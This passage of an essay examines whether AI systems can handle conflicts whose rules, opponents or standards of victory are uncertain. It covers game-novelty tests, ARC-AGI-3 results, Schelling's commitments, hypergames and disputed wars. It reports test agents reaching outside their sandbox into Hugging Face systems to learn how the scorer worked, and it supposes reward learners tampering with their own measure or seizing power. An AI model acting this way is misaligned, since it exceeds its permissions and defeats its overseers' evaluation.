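The models were worse at inferring the strategy of an opponent they knew nothing about. In five solved games against programmed opponents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 won nearly everything they could when given a description of the opponent's strategy. Without the description, they scored 0.81 and 0.71 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible response) to 1 (the best).

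### A change in the middle of play

If a rule changes during play, even with an announcement, a program may have no time to retrain, and it has to continue from a position that made sense under the old rule. SAIL-ON, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested this and the harder case in which nobody announces the change. Its researchers altered games such as Monopoly and did not let the programs go offline to retrain.

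Small changes to a game can have large consequences. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) gives the example of recolouring Boardwalk, the most expensive property on the US Monopoly board. A player normally has to own every property of one colour before building on any of them. If Boardwalk is the only lime-green property, its owner can build at once.

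Another change adds dice. With two dice, a player on Oriental Avenue has a 1 in 18 chance of moving the three squares to Connecticut Avenue, which is in the same colour group. With three dice the chance is 1 in 216, and with four it is zero. Owning a whole colour group therefore earns less, and the railroads become relatively more attractive.

A player will notice an extra die after one roll, but a biased die takes longer to detect. If it lands on six a quarter of the time instead of a sixth, the expected surplus of sixes reaches two standard errors after about 80 rolls. A commander who suspects that the enemy's behaviour has changed may have only three or four observations to go on.

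*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes the program that did best on most measures in one SAIL-ON evaluation. The program looks one move ahead and scores the result by adding up the value of its property, its expected short-term and long-term rent, and the benefit of completing a colour group. The formula uses rents, dice probabilities and the size of each colour group, which the program updates by reading some directly from the game and inferring others from what happens. A changed rent therefore affects its decisions immediately, whereas a trained network would have the old rent built into its weights.

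Each trial had 100 games against three simple programs. The evaluators introduced one change at some point in the trial, kept it for the remaining games, and did not tell the team what it would be. Before any change, the tested program won 76% of its games.

| Kind of change | Trials in which the program correctly reported it (easy, medium, hard) | Games won after the change (easy, medium, hard) |
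|---|---|---|
| New kinds of object or action | 40%, 47%, 48% | 71%, 65%, 29% |
| Different rents, rates and other attributes | 90%, 90%, 75% | 70%, 94%, 62% |
| Different layout or colour groups | 52%, 32%, 32% | 75%, 78%, 82% |

The program often failed to detect a change of layout but won anyway, probably because its formula used the current board either way. It did worst when the change introduced something the formula had no term for. In the hard version of that case it won 29% of games, little better than the 25% expected for each of four equal players, while the best rival program won 43%. So the method handles new values for familiar quantities much better than new elements. The opponents were also weak, so the results don't show how the program would do against good human players.

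Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argued that programs trained by reinforcement learning would have to retrain after even a simple change in rent. Experiments on Atari games give this some support. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) changed the games by overwriting the console's memory during play. Most of the changes made a game easier. For example, in Freeway the player guides a chicken across a busy road, but in the altered version the cars don't move.

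The researchers tested several kinds of agent, most of them from public repositories, that had learned the original games. The agents played the altered versions without further training. About 130 people practised one original game each for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes and an altered version for 15 minutes. In 13 of 15 games, people scored higher on the altered version. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the others did worse.

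In Pong, for example, the computer's paddle moves up and down with the ball, so agents learned to judge the ball's height from that paddle's position. When the researchers made the paddle stand still after returning the ball, the agents lost this cue, although the ball was as visible as before.

The comparison exaggerates the gap in two ways. The researchers picked these 15 alterations partly because most agents did badly on them. Over a wider set of about 30, every agent still got worse, but IMPALA's average stayed above what expert players score on the original games. People could also learn during their 15 minutes on the altered game, while the agents' weights stayed frozen. An earlier paper, *HackAtari* (2024), found that agents could master altered games when they trained on them. The agents struggle to transfer a skill to a changed game, but they can overcome this with more practice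 in a simulator that includes the change. In a war, somebody would have to find out what had changed before agents could practice that way.

### Games with no stated rules or goal

ARC-AGI-3 is the main current test of whether AI can work out a game without being told the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player is told that this is a game and that the aim is to win, but not what counts as winning or what any key does. Each game has several levels that build on one another.

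The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and included it only if at least two of them finished every level on the first attempt. Humans solve 100% of the games in this sense, so some of the people who tried a given game may have failed it.

The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the player needed:

score = (h/a)²,

where a is the player's number of actions and h is roughly the median for the people who completed that level. A player who takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline gets 1%. There is a small bonus for beating the baseline, an unfinished level scores nothing, and later levels count for more. A program that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score 63%, and so might one that played perfectly but failed some of the later levels.

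When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, nearly four times the previous record, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The same model earned both scores, using different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each screen to the model, sends its action back to the game, and determines what information it retains from earlier moves. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own context management to preserve the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

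Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 without it.

The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so 62.7% is the fair figure to compare with Opus 5's 30.2%. The 99.9% score is more informative about whether any AI system can discover unstated rules, provided that the harness used for it contains no hints about the games. In July, after OpenAI had used similar settings with an earlier model, François Chollet, who designed the test, accepted general settings that are available to every customer but rejected harnesses built for the benchmark (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). The foundation had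 seen a custom harness raise Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and leave it at 0% on another.

In November 2026, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, though users complained of faults in its other work. The gain over the earlier 99.9% is negligible if the model used a harness comparable to the adapter, but large if it used the standard harness.

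Some of the progress may come from training on similar puzzles. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of one Witness game with familiar mechanics before making a move, but scored below its predecessor on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. According to The Decoder, Ning thinks this is consistent with training on that type of game but doesn't prove it. Nobody has published the same comparison for Astra.

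Even so, Astra's result is strong evidence against the claim that AI needs to know the rules in advance. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves. MuZero also learned a model of its games, but it needed billions of frames of practice for each Atari game, whereas Astra built its models while playing a game for the first time.

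A player in ARC-AGI-3 can also experiment by pressing a key to see what happens, which is often the quickest way to choose between two guesses about a rule. The language models in Aguilar Martín's study, which had to write a game's rules as code, failed to find a missing rule by reading records of finished games.

### What ARC-AGI-3 leaves out

Players can experiment in these games with unusually little risk. Nothing moves until the player acts, many mistakes set the player back only a few actions, and some games have an Undo key. The designers made the first level of each game easy so that it would teach the basic mechanics, and they reworked games that too few people could solve. A government that wants to know how a rival would respond to a blockade can't undo the blockade, and it can't be sure that a winning move exists.

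The games also lack an opponent who studies the player. In a conflict, the other side can watch an experiment and respond misleadingly, for example by leaving a weapon switched off during the probe. GENSTRAT's games have opponents with hidden cards, but the games come with a rulebook, and each match lasts a single deal, too short for either side to learn much about the other. Neither test requires a model to discover the rules while someone tries to deceive it about them.

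No player in ARC-AGI-3 changes the rules to gain an advantage. SAIL-ON did change rules during play, but its evaluators chose the changes to test the programs. An enemy would instead look for the change that does the most damage and make it when the other side was least able to adapt.

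## Changing the game as a strategic move

People in real conflicts often change the rules because they expect to do better under new rules than by playing well under the old ones. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980, first published 1960) defines a strategic move as one that leads other people to make choices that suit the mover, by changing what they expect the mover to do. Usually the mover does this by giving something up. If a general burns the bridges behind his army, it can no longer retreat, and an enemy who knows this may decide not to fight. In Schelling's terms, the general has visibly and irreversibly lowered some of his own payoffs.

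This kind of move has no use in chess, Go or two-player poker. Schelling points out that when one player's gain is the other's loss, rational players with full information never benefit from committing to a strategy first. Commitments help only when the two sides also share some interest, such as avoiding a ruinous war. So the programs that became superhuman at two-player zero-sum games had nothing to gain from learning to make credible threats, and we can't tell from their victories whether they could.

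### Agendas and players

The political scientist William Riker (1986), in *The art of political manipulation*, tells twelve stories of people who got their way by outmanoeuvring others, often by changing what the others were choosing between. Suppose three equal factions rank three options like this:

| Faction | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
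| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose that, of three factions, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The chair holds a vote on two options and then puts the winner against the third. If every faction votes for the option it prefers in each round, the option held back until last always wins, so the chair can get any result by choosing the order. A chair from faction 1, whose favorite is A, would hold back A, expecting B to beat C and then lose to A. But faction 2 likes A least and can foresee that B would lose to A. If it votes for C in the first round instead, C wins both rounds, which is the worst result for faction 1.

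One of Riker's cases is Abraham Lincoln's contest with Stephen Douglas for a Senate seat in Illinois. In their debate at Freeport in 1858, Lincoln asked whether the people of a territory could exclude slavery before it became a state. Douglas would lose votes in Illinois if he said no and support in the South if he said yes. He said yes and kept his seat, but his party split in 1860 and Lincoln won the presidency.

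It is less clear that Lincoln planned this. According to Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Freeport, August 27, 1858*, his friends objected to the questions beforehand, and people later took his reply as an admission that he would lose the Senate race but win the presidency. In *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, Mackie (2009) challenges Riker's broader account, in which Democratic leaders had suppressed the slavery issue since the Missouri Compromise of 1820. Lincoln's question could split the Democrats only because they already disagreed about slavery.

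*Right Game* (Brandenburger and Nalebuff, 2009) applies similar ideas to business, advising companies to change who is competing, what value each player brings, and which rules and tactics the players use. When Holland Sweetener tried to take Coke's and Pepsi's business from NutraSweet, its bid strengthened the two buyers' bargaining position, but NutraSweet kept the contract. Holland Sweetener had changed the game for the buyers' benefit and could have asked them to pay for it. A reviewer in strategy+business found Brandenburger and Nalebuff's book *Co-opetition* full of interesting case histories, but complained that much of what it called game theory was common sense. Strategists can use the list to decide which parts of a game to consider changing, but they still have to come up with the change themselves.

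### Five things a player can change

In a real conflict, a player may be able to change who takes part, what the participants can do, what they stand to gain or lose, what they know, and whether anyone enforces the rules. Schelling gives an example of each.

A country can change a game by changing who the players are. During the Korean War, the United States could give South Korean troops access to prisoner-of-war camps, which let the troops release prisoners on their own. The decision then belonged to the South Koreans, so there was less to gain from threatening the Americans over it.

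**Options.** In May 1957 striking Japanese railway workers sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations and stopped 192 trains. An engineer could no longer drive on without killing someone. Schelling suggests that the engineer set the train moving slowly, climb down where everybody can see him, and leave the strikers to get out of the way. The strikers can defeat this by chaining themselves to the track and throwing away the key, but only if they let him know before he leaves the controls.

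**Payoffs.** In the same war, according to unofficial reports, the US Treasury froze the assets of some non-Communist Chinese along with those of Communists. The non-Communist owners had relatives in China, whom the government there could threaten in order to extort money. The freeze made sending money difficult and punishable, so the government had less to gain from such threats.

A secret ballot changes the information available to players by preventing voters from proving how they voted. Anyone who bribes or threatens voters can't tell whether they complied, so bribes and threats lose most of their value. Secrecy has to be compulsory, because voters who were allowed to show their ballots could be pressured to do so.

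**Enforcement.** Under Prohibition, American courts did not enforce contracts for liquor or protect the labels on bottles, so only the bigger gangs could guarantee the quality of what they sold. This helped them build monopolies. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) points out that negotiators in foreign policy can even dissolve the institutions that enforce the rules.

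### A worked example

A company has a market to itself, and a rival is deciding whether to enter. If the rival enters, the company can accommodate it by sharing the market, or fight it with a price war. Each pair of numbers gives the rival's payoff first, then the company's.

| Company's first move | Rival stays out | Rival enters, company accommodates | Rival enters, company fights |
|---|---|---|---|
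| Does nothing | 0, 10 | 4, 5 | −2, 3 |
| Sinks 3 into extra capacity | 0, 7 | 4, 2 | −2, 3 |

In the top row, the company would like to threaten a price war. But once the rival has entered, the company gets 5 by accommodating and only 3 by fighting, so the rival ignores the threat, enters, and gets 4.

The extra capacity costs 3 and helps only in a price war, where it earns back that 3. The company therefore still gets 3 if it fights, but now only 2 if it accommodates the rival. The rival can see that the company would fight, so it stays out, and the company gets 7. That is 2 more than before, even though two of the company's three possible payoffs have fallen and none has risen.

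More generally, let the capacity cost k and be worth v in a price war. After entry, the company compares

3 − k + v for fighting with 5 − k for accommodating.

The cost k cancels out, so the threat is credible whenever v is more than 2, however much the company spent. Spending makes a threat more believable only if it also makes carrying out the threat more attractive. The cost does determine whether deterrence is worthwhile. The company ends up with 10 − k instead of 5, so it gains only if k is less than 5.

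Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, adds that other players have to be able to observe a commitment, and that the player who makes it must not be able to reverse it. If the company could sell the capacity for more than 1 after the rival entered, accommodating would again pay more than fighting, and the threat would fail. If the rival can't see the investment and thinks there is a probability p that the company has made it, the rival expects

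4(1 − p) − 2p = 4 − 6p

from entering, and will enter unless p is above two-thirds. A company that invests in secret and then faces entry gets 3, which is worse than if it had never invested.

### When the two sides see different games

In the example, both companies know which game they are playing. In 1977 the theorist Peter Bennett introduced the term "hypergame" for conflicts where they may not. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, write a hypergame as

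H = (N, {Gᵢ}),

where N is the set of players and Gᵢ is the game as player i sees it, with its own list of players, actions and preferences. They illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player doesn't know that scissors exists. Under the usual scoring, that player will think paper can't lose, and an opponent who knows about scissors can win every round.

Kovach, Gibson and Lamont (2015), in *Hypergame Theory*, distinguish several levels. At the first level, neither side realises that they see different games. At the second, at least one side does and can take advantage of it. That is risky, because the other side may know more than it seems to. The theorist Russell Vane proposed allowing for this by reducing a plan's expected payoff:

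adjusted payoff = EU − (EU − G)g.

EU is the expected payoff if the guess about the opponent is right, g is the probability that the opponent has seen through the plan, and G is the worst payoff in that case. In rock-paper-scissors, scissors earns 1 if the opponent plays paper as expected and −1 if the opponent has seen through the plan and plays rock, so the adjusted payoff is 1 − 2g. Playing at random earns 0 on average against anyone, so scissors is better only if g is below one-half.

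A classic application of hypergames is the fall of France in 1940. The French expected the main German attack to come through Belgium, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France*, the first three German drafts, written between October 1939 and January 1940, placed it there. General Heinz Guderian then convinced Erich von Manstein, another German general, that tanks could get through the Ardennes forest, and Manstein convinced Hitler. In the hypergame version, the German table includes an attack through the Ardennes, which the French table lacks, and each side makes a sensible choice based on its own table.

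A weakness of this account is that analysts draw up such tables after they know who won, when it is easy to explain a defeat by leaving out the option that caused it. The French had maps of the Ardennes, so it is more accurate to say that they dismissed the route than that they overlooked it. Vane's version of the model represents this by keeping the option in the table with a probability of zero. *Trying Not to Lose It* reports that historians commonly blame the defeat on French doctrine and the Allies' use of armour, and argues that poor Allied planning deserves more attention.

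### Whether any move lies outside every model

A solver given only the top row of the entry table will never select investment in capacity. If someone adds the investment as an opening move, changing the game becomes an ordinary move in a larger game, and the solver works backwards, compares the payoffs of 5 and 7, and selects the investment.

Schelling took a game in which each side has two choices and let one player commit beforehand, which expanded the two-by-two table to twelve rows and eight columns. When he gave each side three choices and let both make commitments, he calculated that the table would have more than 10¹⁰⁰ columns, though the game is not terribly hard to analyse as a tree. The number of possibilities is therefore not always the main obstacle. The harder part is thinking of the commitment and adding it to the model. Schelling warned that a theorist who starts from a finished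 table learns nothing about commitments, because the table no longer shows them as separate moves.

Anyone who can describe a move can build a model that includes it, but any model small enough to search will leave some moves out. A complete simulation of the world's physics, like the one Isaac King imagined in his exchange with Timothy Lee, would in principle contain every move. But it would represent them as movements of particles, and a planner would have no practical way to find "offer the neighbouring country an alliance" among them.

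Game theorists call this problem unawareness. A player who thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack through a forest is uncertain about it and can send scouts, while an unaware player has never thought of the forest and assigns the attack no probability at all. John Harsanyi's standard treatment of incomplete information assumes that players assign probabilities to what their opponents might do or want. *HYPANT* (Brumley, 2003) reports Bennett's objection that real players don't think this way. Later theorists proved that any hypergame can be rewritten in Harsanyi's terms, but the person rewriting it must know both sides' lists of options.

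*Self-confirming Games* (2017) examines what happens when players learn of new actions during play. In a self-confirming equilibrium, every player chooses well given their beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts those beliefs. If players start out unaware of some actions, there may be no such equilibrium, because rational play can reveal something that contradicts a player's understanding of the game. In the entry example, a rival that has never heard of investing in capacity expects to enter and be accommodated, but must reconsider when it sees the company building a factory.

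*Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) proves that in any finite game of this kind, some process of rational play and discovery leads to a version of the game that reveals nothing new. Players may still be unaware of things their play never reveals. The proof assumes that players do their best in the game they currently see, without planning for later discoveries, and that the theorist has listed all the actions in advance. It doesn't guarantee the same outcome in a conflict where people keep inventing new moves.

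A planner can allow for moves it can't name by including an outcome called "something I haven't thought of". Suppose the rival in the entry example expects to gain 4, but thinks there is a probability q of an unforeseen response that would cost it L. It should enter only if

q < 4/(4 + L).

If the loss would be 2, the rival should enter unless an unforeseen response is more than 67% likely. If the loss would be 96, it should stay out if the chance of such a response is above 4%. The formula is easy to use, but nobody has good data for the probability q or the loss L, and a planner that sets them too high will never act.

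Even a complete list of moves would not show how people will respond to them. A threat works only if the other side understands and believes it. Schelling thought that deduction alone could not establish whether they will, any more than it could prove that a joke is funny. Similarly, self-play alone did not teach the Diplomacy programs how people cooperate.

### Whom rule changes favour

A weaker side can refuse to play the game that the stronger side is good at. Guerrillas avoid pitched battles and try to outlast an army they can't defeat. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise, the commander of the weaker side also declined to fight the way his opponents expected.

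Schelling's story of a robber with six bullets who holds up twenty men shows that outnumbering an opponent may count for little. The men could overwhelm him if they were willing to lose six, but he can stop them by announcing that he will shoot the first man to move. If fourteen of the men can push the other six forward, however, the robber sees that he will lose and surrenders without firing, so the six are better off because they had no choice.

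But many changes require money or authority. The company in the entry example must spend 3 before it earns anything, and a poorer company might not be able to afford that. Only a government can freeze bank accounts or make ballots secret. In another of Riker's stories, a parliamentary trick defeated the Equal Rights Amendment in the Virginia Senate in 1980, and only members of that senate could use it. An AI that thinks of such a change still needs someone with the power to make it.

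A more capable agent may also notice more possible changes. Suppose there are 50 changes that would each help one side if the other had not thought of it. The better searcher notices each with a probability of 10%, and the other side notices each with a probability of 5%, independently. The chance that the better searcher has at least one surprise is

1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.95)⁵⁰ ≈ 99%,

and the chance for the other side is

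1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.90)⁵⁰ ≈ 90%.

With only five possible changes, the chances are 39% and 21%. So if there are many ways to change the game and one surprise is enough to win, being twice as good at finding them gives only a small advantage, and much may depend on who acts first. If surprises add up, the average number each side has matters more, and the better searcher has 4.75 to the other side's 2.25. The calculation also assumes that both sides can carry out any change they think of.

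### Programs that surprised the rule-makers

In 1981 Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed the winning fleet in a national tournament of Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a science-fiction wargame in which each entrant spends an imaginary trillion credits on warships. Most entrants built about 20 fast, expensive ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It could lose more ships than its opponents and still outlast them.

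The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a new design. They then told him they would end the tournament if he won a third time, and he stopped entering. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first victory and the program 40%, because he had regularly gone through its ideas and thrown out the bad ones.

Eurisko had a complete rulebook, a clear definition of winning, and simulated battles in which to test fleets. It found designs that its opponents had not considered, but it was the organisers who changed the rules. When those changes failed to stop Eurisko from winning, the organisers could still exclude the player.

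In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills acted on systems outside the test, which belonged to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

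If METR is right, the agents went outside the game to learn about its payoffs. A chess program can't do this, because its simulator allows only legal moves. The incident is therefore good evidence that some AI systems can act outside the game their designers had in mind, but much weaker evidence that they could outmanoeuvre an opponent who expected this. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after it ended, and moved to contain them. OpenAI could do this because it ran the test, but in a war there may be nobody with that kind of control over either side.

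## Winning when the sides dispute what counts as victory

A government that is losing by one standard can adopt another, which a chess player cannot do. A game's payoff depends only on the player and the final state, which gives the reward four properties:

- It is fixed beforehand. Checkmate means the same at the end of a game as at the start.
- It is observable at the end. The game stops, and the final position contains everything needed to score it.
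- It is the same for every judge. Two honest people who know the rules will give the same result.
- It is beyond the players' power to redefine. A player can change the position but not what the position is worth.

Some wars come close to this. The Allies announced in January 1943 they would accept only unconditional surrender from Germany. German commanders surrendered on those terms in May 1945, and hardly anyone has disputed the result since. Other wars lack one or more of the properties.

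### Aims that change during the war

Clausewitz argued in *On War* (1832) that war is an instrument of policy, so the political aim determines what counts as success. He added that political aims can change greatly during a war, because events affect what each side thinks it can get.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a recent example. *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* (Scribner, Axios, 2026) quotes President Trump listing four aims on 2 March. *Some of Trump's Iran war objectives remain unfulfilled* (AP, 2026) reports a list of five from about three weeks into the war.

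| Aim | 2 March | About 20 March |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy Iran's missiles | Yes, with the means to make them | Yes |
| Destroy its arms industry | Only for missiles | Yes, as a separate aim |
| Destroy its navy | Yes | Yes, with the air force |
| Keep it from getting nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Stop it from arming groups abroad | Yes | Not listed |
| Protect US allies in the region | Not listed | Yes |

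Suppose the bombing had destroyed Iran's missiles, arms industry, navy and air force and achieved nothing else. With one point for each aim achieved, it would score two out of four on the earlier list and three out of five on the later one. The later list also left the policing of the Strait of Hormuz to other countries, but by April Trump had made reopening the strait a condition for ending the war.

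The administration maintained that its aims had not changed, and the White House told AP that stopping the armed groups was still a key goal. The demand that Iran never have a nuclear weapon did stay constant. Changing the other aims was not necessarily bad strategy, since it may be wise for a government to drop an aim it finds out of reach. But anyone training a program on this war would have to decide which list of aims to use when scoring the program's play.

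### Results that do not last

Clausewitz also warned that the result of a war is not always final, because the defeated state may see it as a temporary misfortune that later politics can repair. On 17 June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end hostilities, and Trump said it achieved everything he had set out to do. On 8 July, after the settlement collapsed, he said "it's over". A program that scored the war at the signing would have had to withdraw the score three weeks later.

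In November, Trump claimed victory while US forces were striking an island in the strait and his secretary of state reported no progress in talks, according to Euronews' *Trump says US has ‘won’ Iran war as Rubio reports no progress* (2026). Business Standard's *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war* later described the conflict as deadlocked.

The rules of chess determine when a game is over, but a war usually ends only when both sides stop fighting. In *Every War Must End* (1971), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that governments plan their opening campaigns in detail but give much less thought to how the fighting will produce the peace they want. Japan's leaders, for instance, prepared the attack on Pearl Harbor meticulously but had only vague hopes about how a war with the United States would end. Iklé also stressed that peace often depends on arguments inside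 the enemy's government, which the winning side cannot settle.

Researchers could score every war at a set date, such as five years after the fighting stops. This would give each war a definite result, but by then elections, economic crises and other wars would also have affected that result.

### Judges who disagree

In *Failing to Win* (2006), Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney examine why people's views of who won often differ from the results on the ground. They distinguish "score-keeping", in which people compare gains and losses with each side's aims, from "match-fixing", in which expectations, dramatic events and social pressure shape their judgment.

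The Tet offensive is one of their cases. In early 1968 communist forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities across South Vietnam. They lost tens of thousands of fighters, failed to start the popular uprising they had hoped for, and held almost nothing for long. Many Americans nevertheless saw the offensive as a disaster for their own side, partly because officials had spent the previous autumn telling them that the war was going well. But the public may also have had good reason to be pessimistic, because an enemy that could attack across the whole country after three years of heavy losses was not close to collapse, even if it lost the battles.

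In October 1973 Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. Within three weeks Israeli forces had recovered, crossed the Suez Canal, and surrounded an Egyptian army. Israelis nevertheless treated the war as a failure, and their prime minister resigned the following year, while Egypt celebrates it as a victory. Under a peace treaty, Egypt regained all of the Sinai peninsula by 1982, so someone judging the war then might side with the Egyptians.

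Suppose half the judges score Egypt's war as +1 and half as −1. A program trained like AlphaZero, to minimize squared error, would learn to predict the average, 0, which is the score for a draw, even though none of the judges believes the war was a draw.

Sides that dispute who won can also agree about what happened. In July 2026 the United States, Israel and Iran all claimed to have achieved their main aims, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wer hat den Iran-Krieg gewonnen?* ("Who won the Iran war?"). All three claims could be true if the aims differed, for example if one side wanted to destroy missiles and another wanted its government to survive. Each side could then have its own clear reward.

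### Players who keep their own score

KIOS's *How Trump's Iran war objectives have shifted over time* (2026) shows one side reinterpreting what counts as victory. On 6 March Trump demanded unconditional surrender. A week later he said it didn't matter whether Iran said it had surrendered, as long as the United States was dominant. On 23 March he said there was "automatically a regime change" because the previous leaders were dead, although the new supreme leader was the previous one's son.

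Politicians have reason to describe a result as the one they wanted. Similarly, a program that learns from reward could learn to change the score if it can influence the measurement, because that may be easier than winning the war.

### When a number stands in for victory

Governments at war cannot wait years to learn whether they have won, so they measure their progress in the meantime. They choose a measure based on their theory of victory, an account of how their actions will bring about the political result they want. In Vietnam, American commanders hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, so that North Vietnam would give up. They called the point where losses overtook replacements the "crossover point" and tracked progress towards it with the body count, the number of enemy dead.

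Units could raise the body count without weakening the enemy, by exaggerating it or by including dead civilians. For *The War Managers* (1977), the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed army generals who had served in Vietnam. Only 2% thought the body count was a valid measure of progress, and 61% said it was often inflated.

In Operation Speedy Express, which began in the Mekong Delta in late 1968, an American division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead but captured only about 750 weapons. An army inspector general's inquiry later estimated that the operation might have killed 5,000 to 7,000 civilians.

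A short calculation shows how the count could rise while the enemy grew stronger. Suppose a body count of n includes a share c of civilians, and each civilian death leads r people to join the enemy. The enemy's strength then changes by

n[cr − (1 − c)],

which is positive whenever r is more than (1 − c)/c. If all the civilians in the inspector general's estimate were in the division's count, c was between 46% and 64%. Speedy Express would then have strengthened the enemy if each civilian death produced more than about 1.2 recruits at the lower estimate, or 0.6 at the higher one. Nobody knows the true value of r, and the body count is the same whatever it is.

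The US command could also adjust the other half of the crossover calculation, its estimate of enemy strength. In 1967 it left part-time village militias out of the estimate. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, objected that the true total might be about twice as high.

The Hamlet Evaluation System, introduced the same year, measured control of the countryside instead of deaths. Every month American advisers graded some 12,000 hamlets from A (most secure) to E, with V for those controlled by the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South. The grades combined 18 indicators of security and development. Advisers had an incentive to report progress, and in 1970 a revised system had them answer more factual questions, which a computer turned into grades.

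By the early 1970s the system rated more than 90% of South Vietnam's people as living in hamlets that were at least relatively secure, which may have been roughly accurate. But in April 1975 the South fell to regular North Vietnamese divisions with tanks, and safety from guerrillas was a poor guide to whether the South could stop them. People corrupted the body count, but officials could have rated the hamlets honestly and still failed to measure what decided the war.

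Both are examples of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. A learning program would probably find the gaps between a measure and the real aim faster than army officers did, because it can try millions of variations and keep whatever raises the number.

### Goals that are easy to check

Some goals in a conflict are clear. Observers can usually tell who holds a capital, who controls a computer network, and whether an organisation has survived. A program can check these things at the end of every simulated war.

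But a clear goal may be the wrong one. Napoleon captured Moscow in September 1812 and waited five weeks for the tsar to ask for terms. The tsar never did, and Napoleon lost most of his remaining army on the way home. A program rewarded for taking Moscow would have earned its reward even though the campaign failed.

Another reply is that money, territory and access to important systems or people are useful for almost any final aim. Bostrom similarly argues that AI systems with very different goals would have reason to acquire resources. A program could therefore practise acquiring such things before anyone has decided how to use them.

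Suppose one plan captures a province but loses an ally, and another keeps the ally but gives up the province. A score that adds up territory and allies needs a weight for each, and the weights determine which plan scores higher. Straka and colleagues gave some of their Generals.io agents extra reward for land and soldiers, and could check whether this helped by counting wins. But to check the weights for a war, a developer would need the final score that the weights were supposed to replace.

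A third reply is that an agent needs only its own criterion of success, which resolves much of the problem. A conqueror does not need the conquered to agree that he has won. Disagreement over who won the 1973 war would not have stopped Egypt from pursuing a fixed aim of its own, such as recovering the Sinai. Other people's opinions matter only if the aim depends on them, as when a government must win the next election or a state wants its enemies to fear it.

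These replies show that an agent in a war can have a definite goal. Training also requires scoring a very large number of episodes. If the goal is to hold a capital a year from now, a simulator can score each episode with almost no extra work, and the scores are as reliable as the simulator. So for simple goals, lacking a clear reward adds little to the difficulty of lacking a simulator. If the goal is a lasting peace on acceptable terms, developers would still have to work out how to score it, even with a perfect simulator.

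The lack of a clear reward is therefore a more serious obstacle to training a good adviser for a government than to training an AI whose only goal is to seize and keep power. People usually raise the simulator objection against predictions of the power-seeking AI, and this part of the objection is weaker in that case than it first appears. It still has some force, because keeping power has no end date and Clausewitz's warning about results that do not last applies to conquerors too.

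### Grading strategy without a scoreboard

When no program can compute a score, people can judge a plan instead. AI developers increasingly use language models to do this, often with a rubric, which is a list of criteria and the marks for each. A model can grade thousands of plans in a day. If better strategies reliably got higher grades, the grades could supply some of the reward that wars lack.

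*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint, summarises research on such judges. In a 2023 study, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on a set of open-ended questions, but judges of this kind also favoured longer answers and their own writing. Another study found that a judge's verdict can depend on the order of the answers. A 2026 study of rubrics found that a rubric may be easy to exploit even when judges agree closely.

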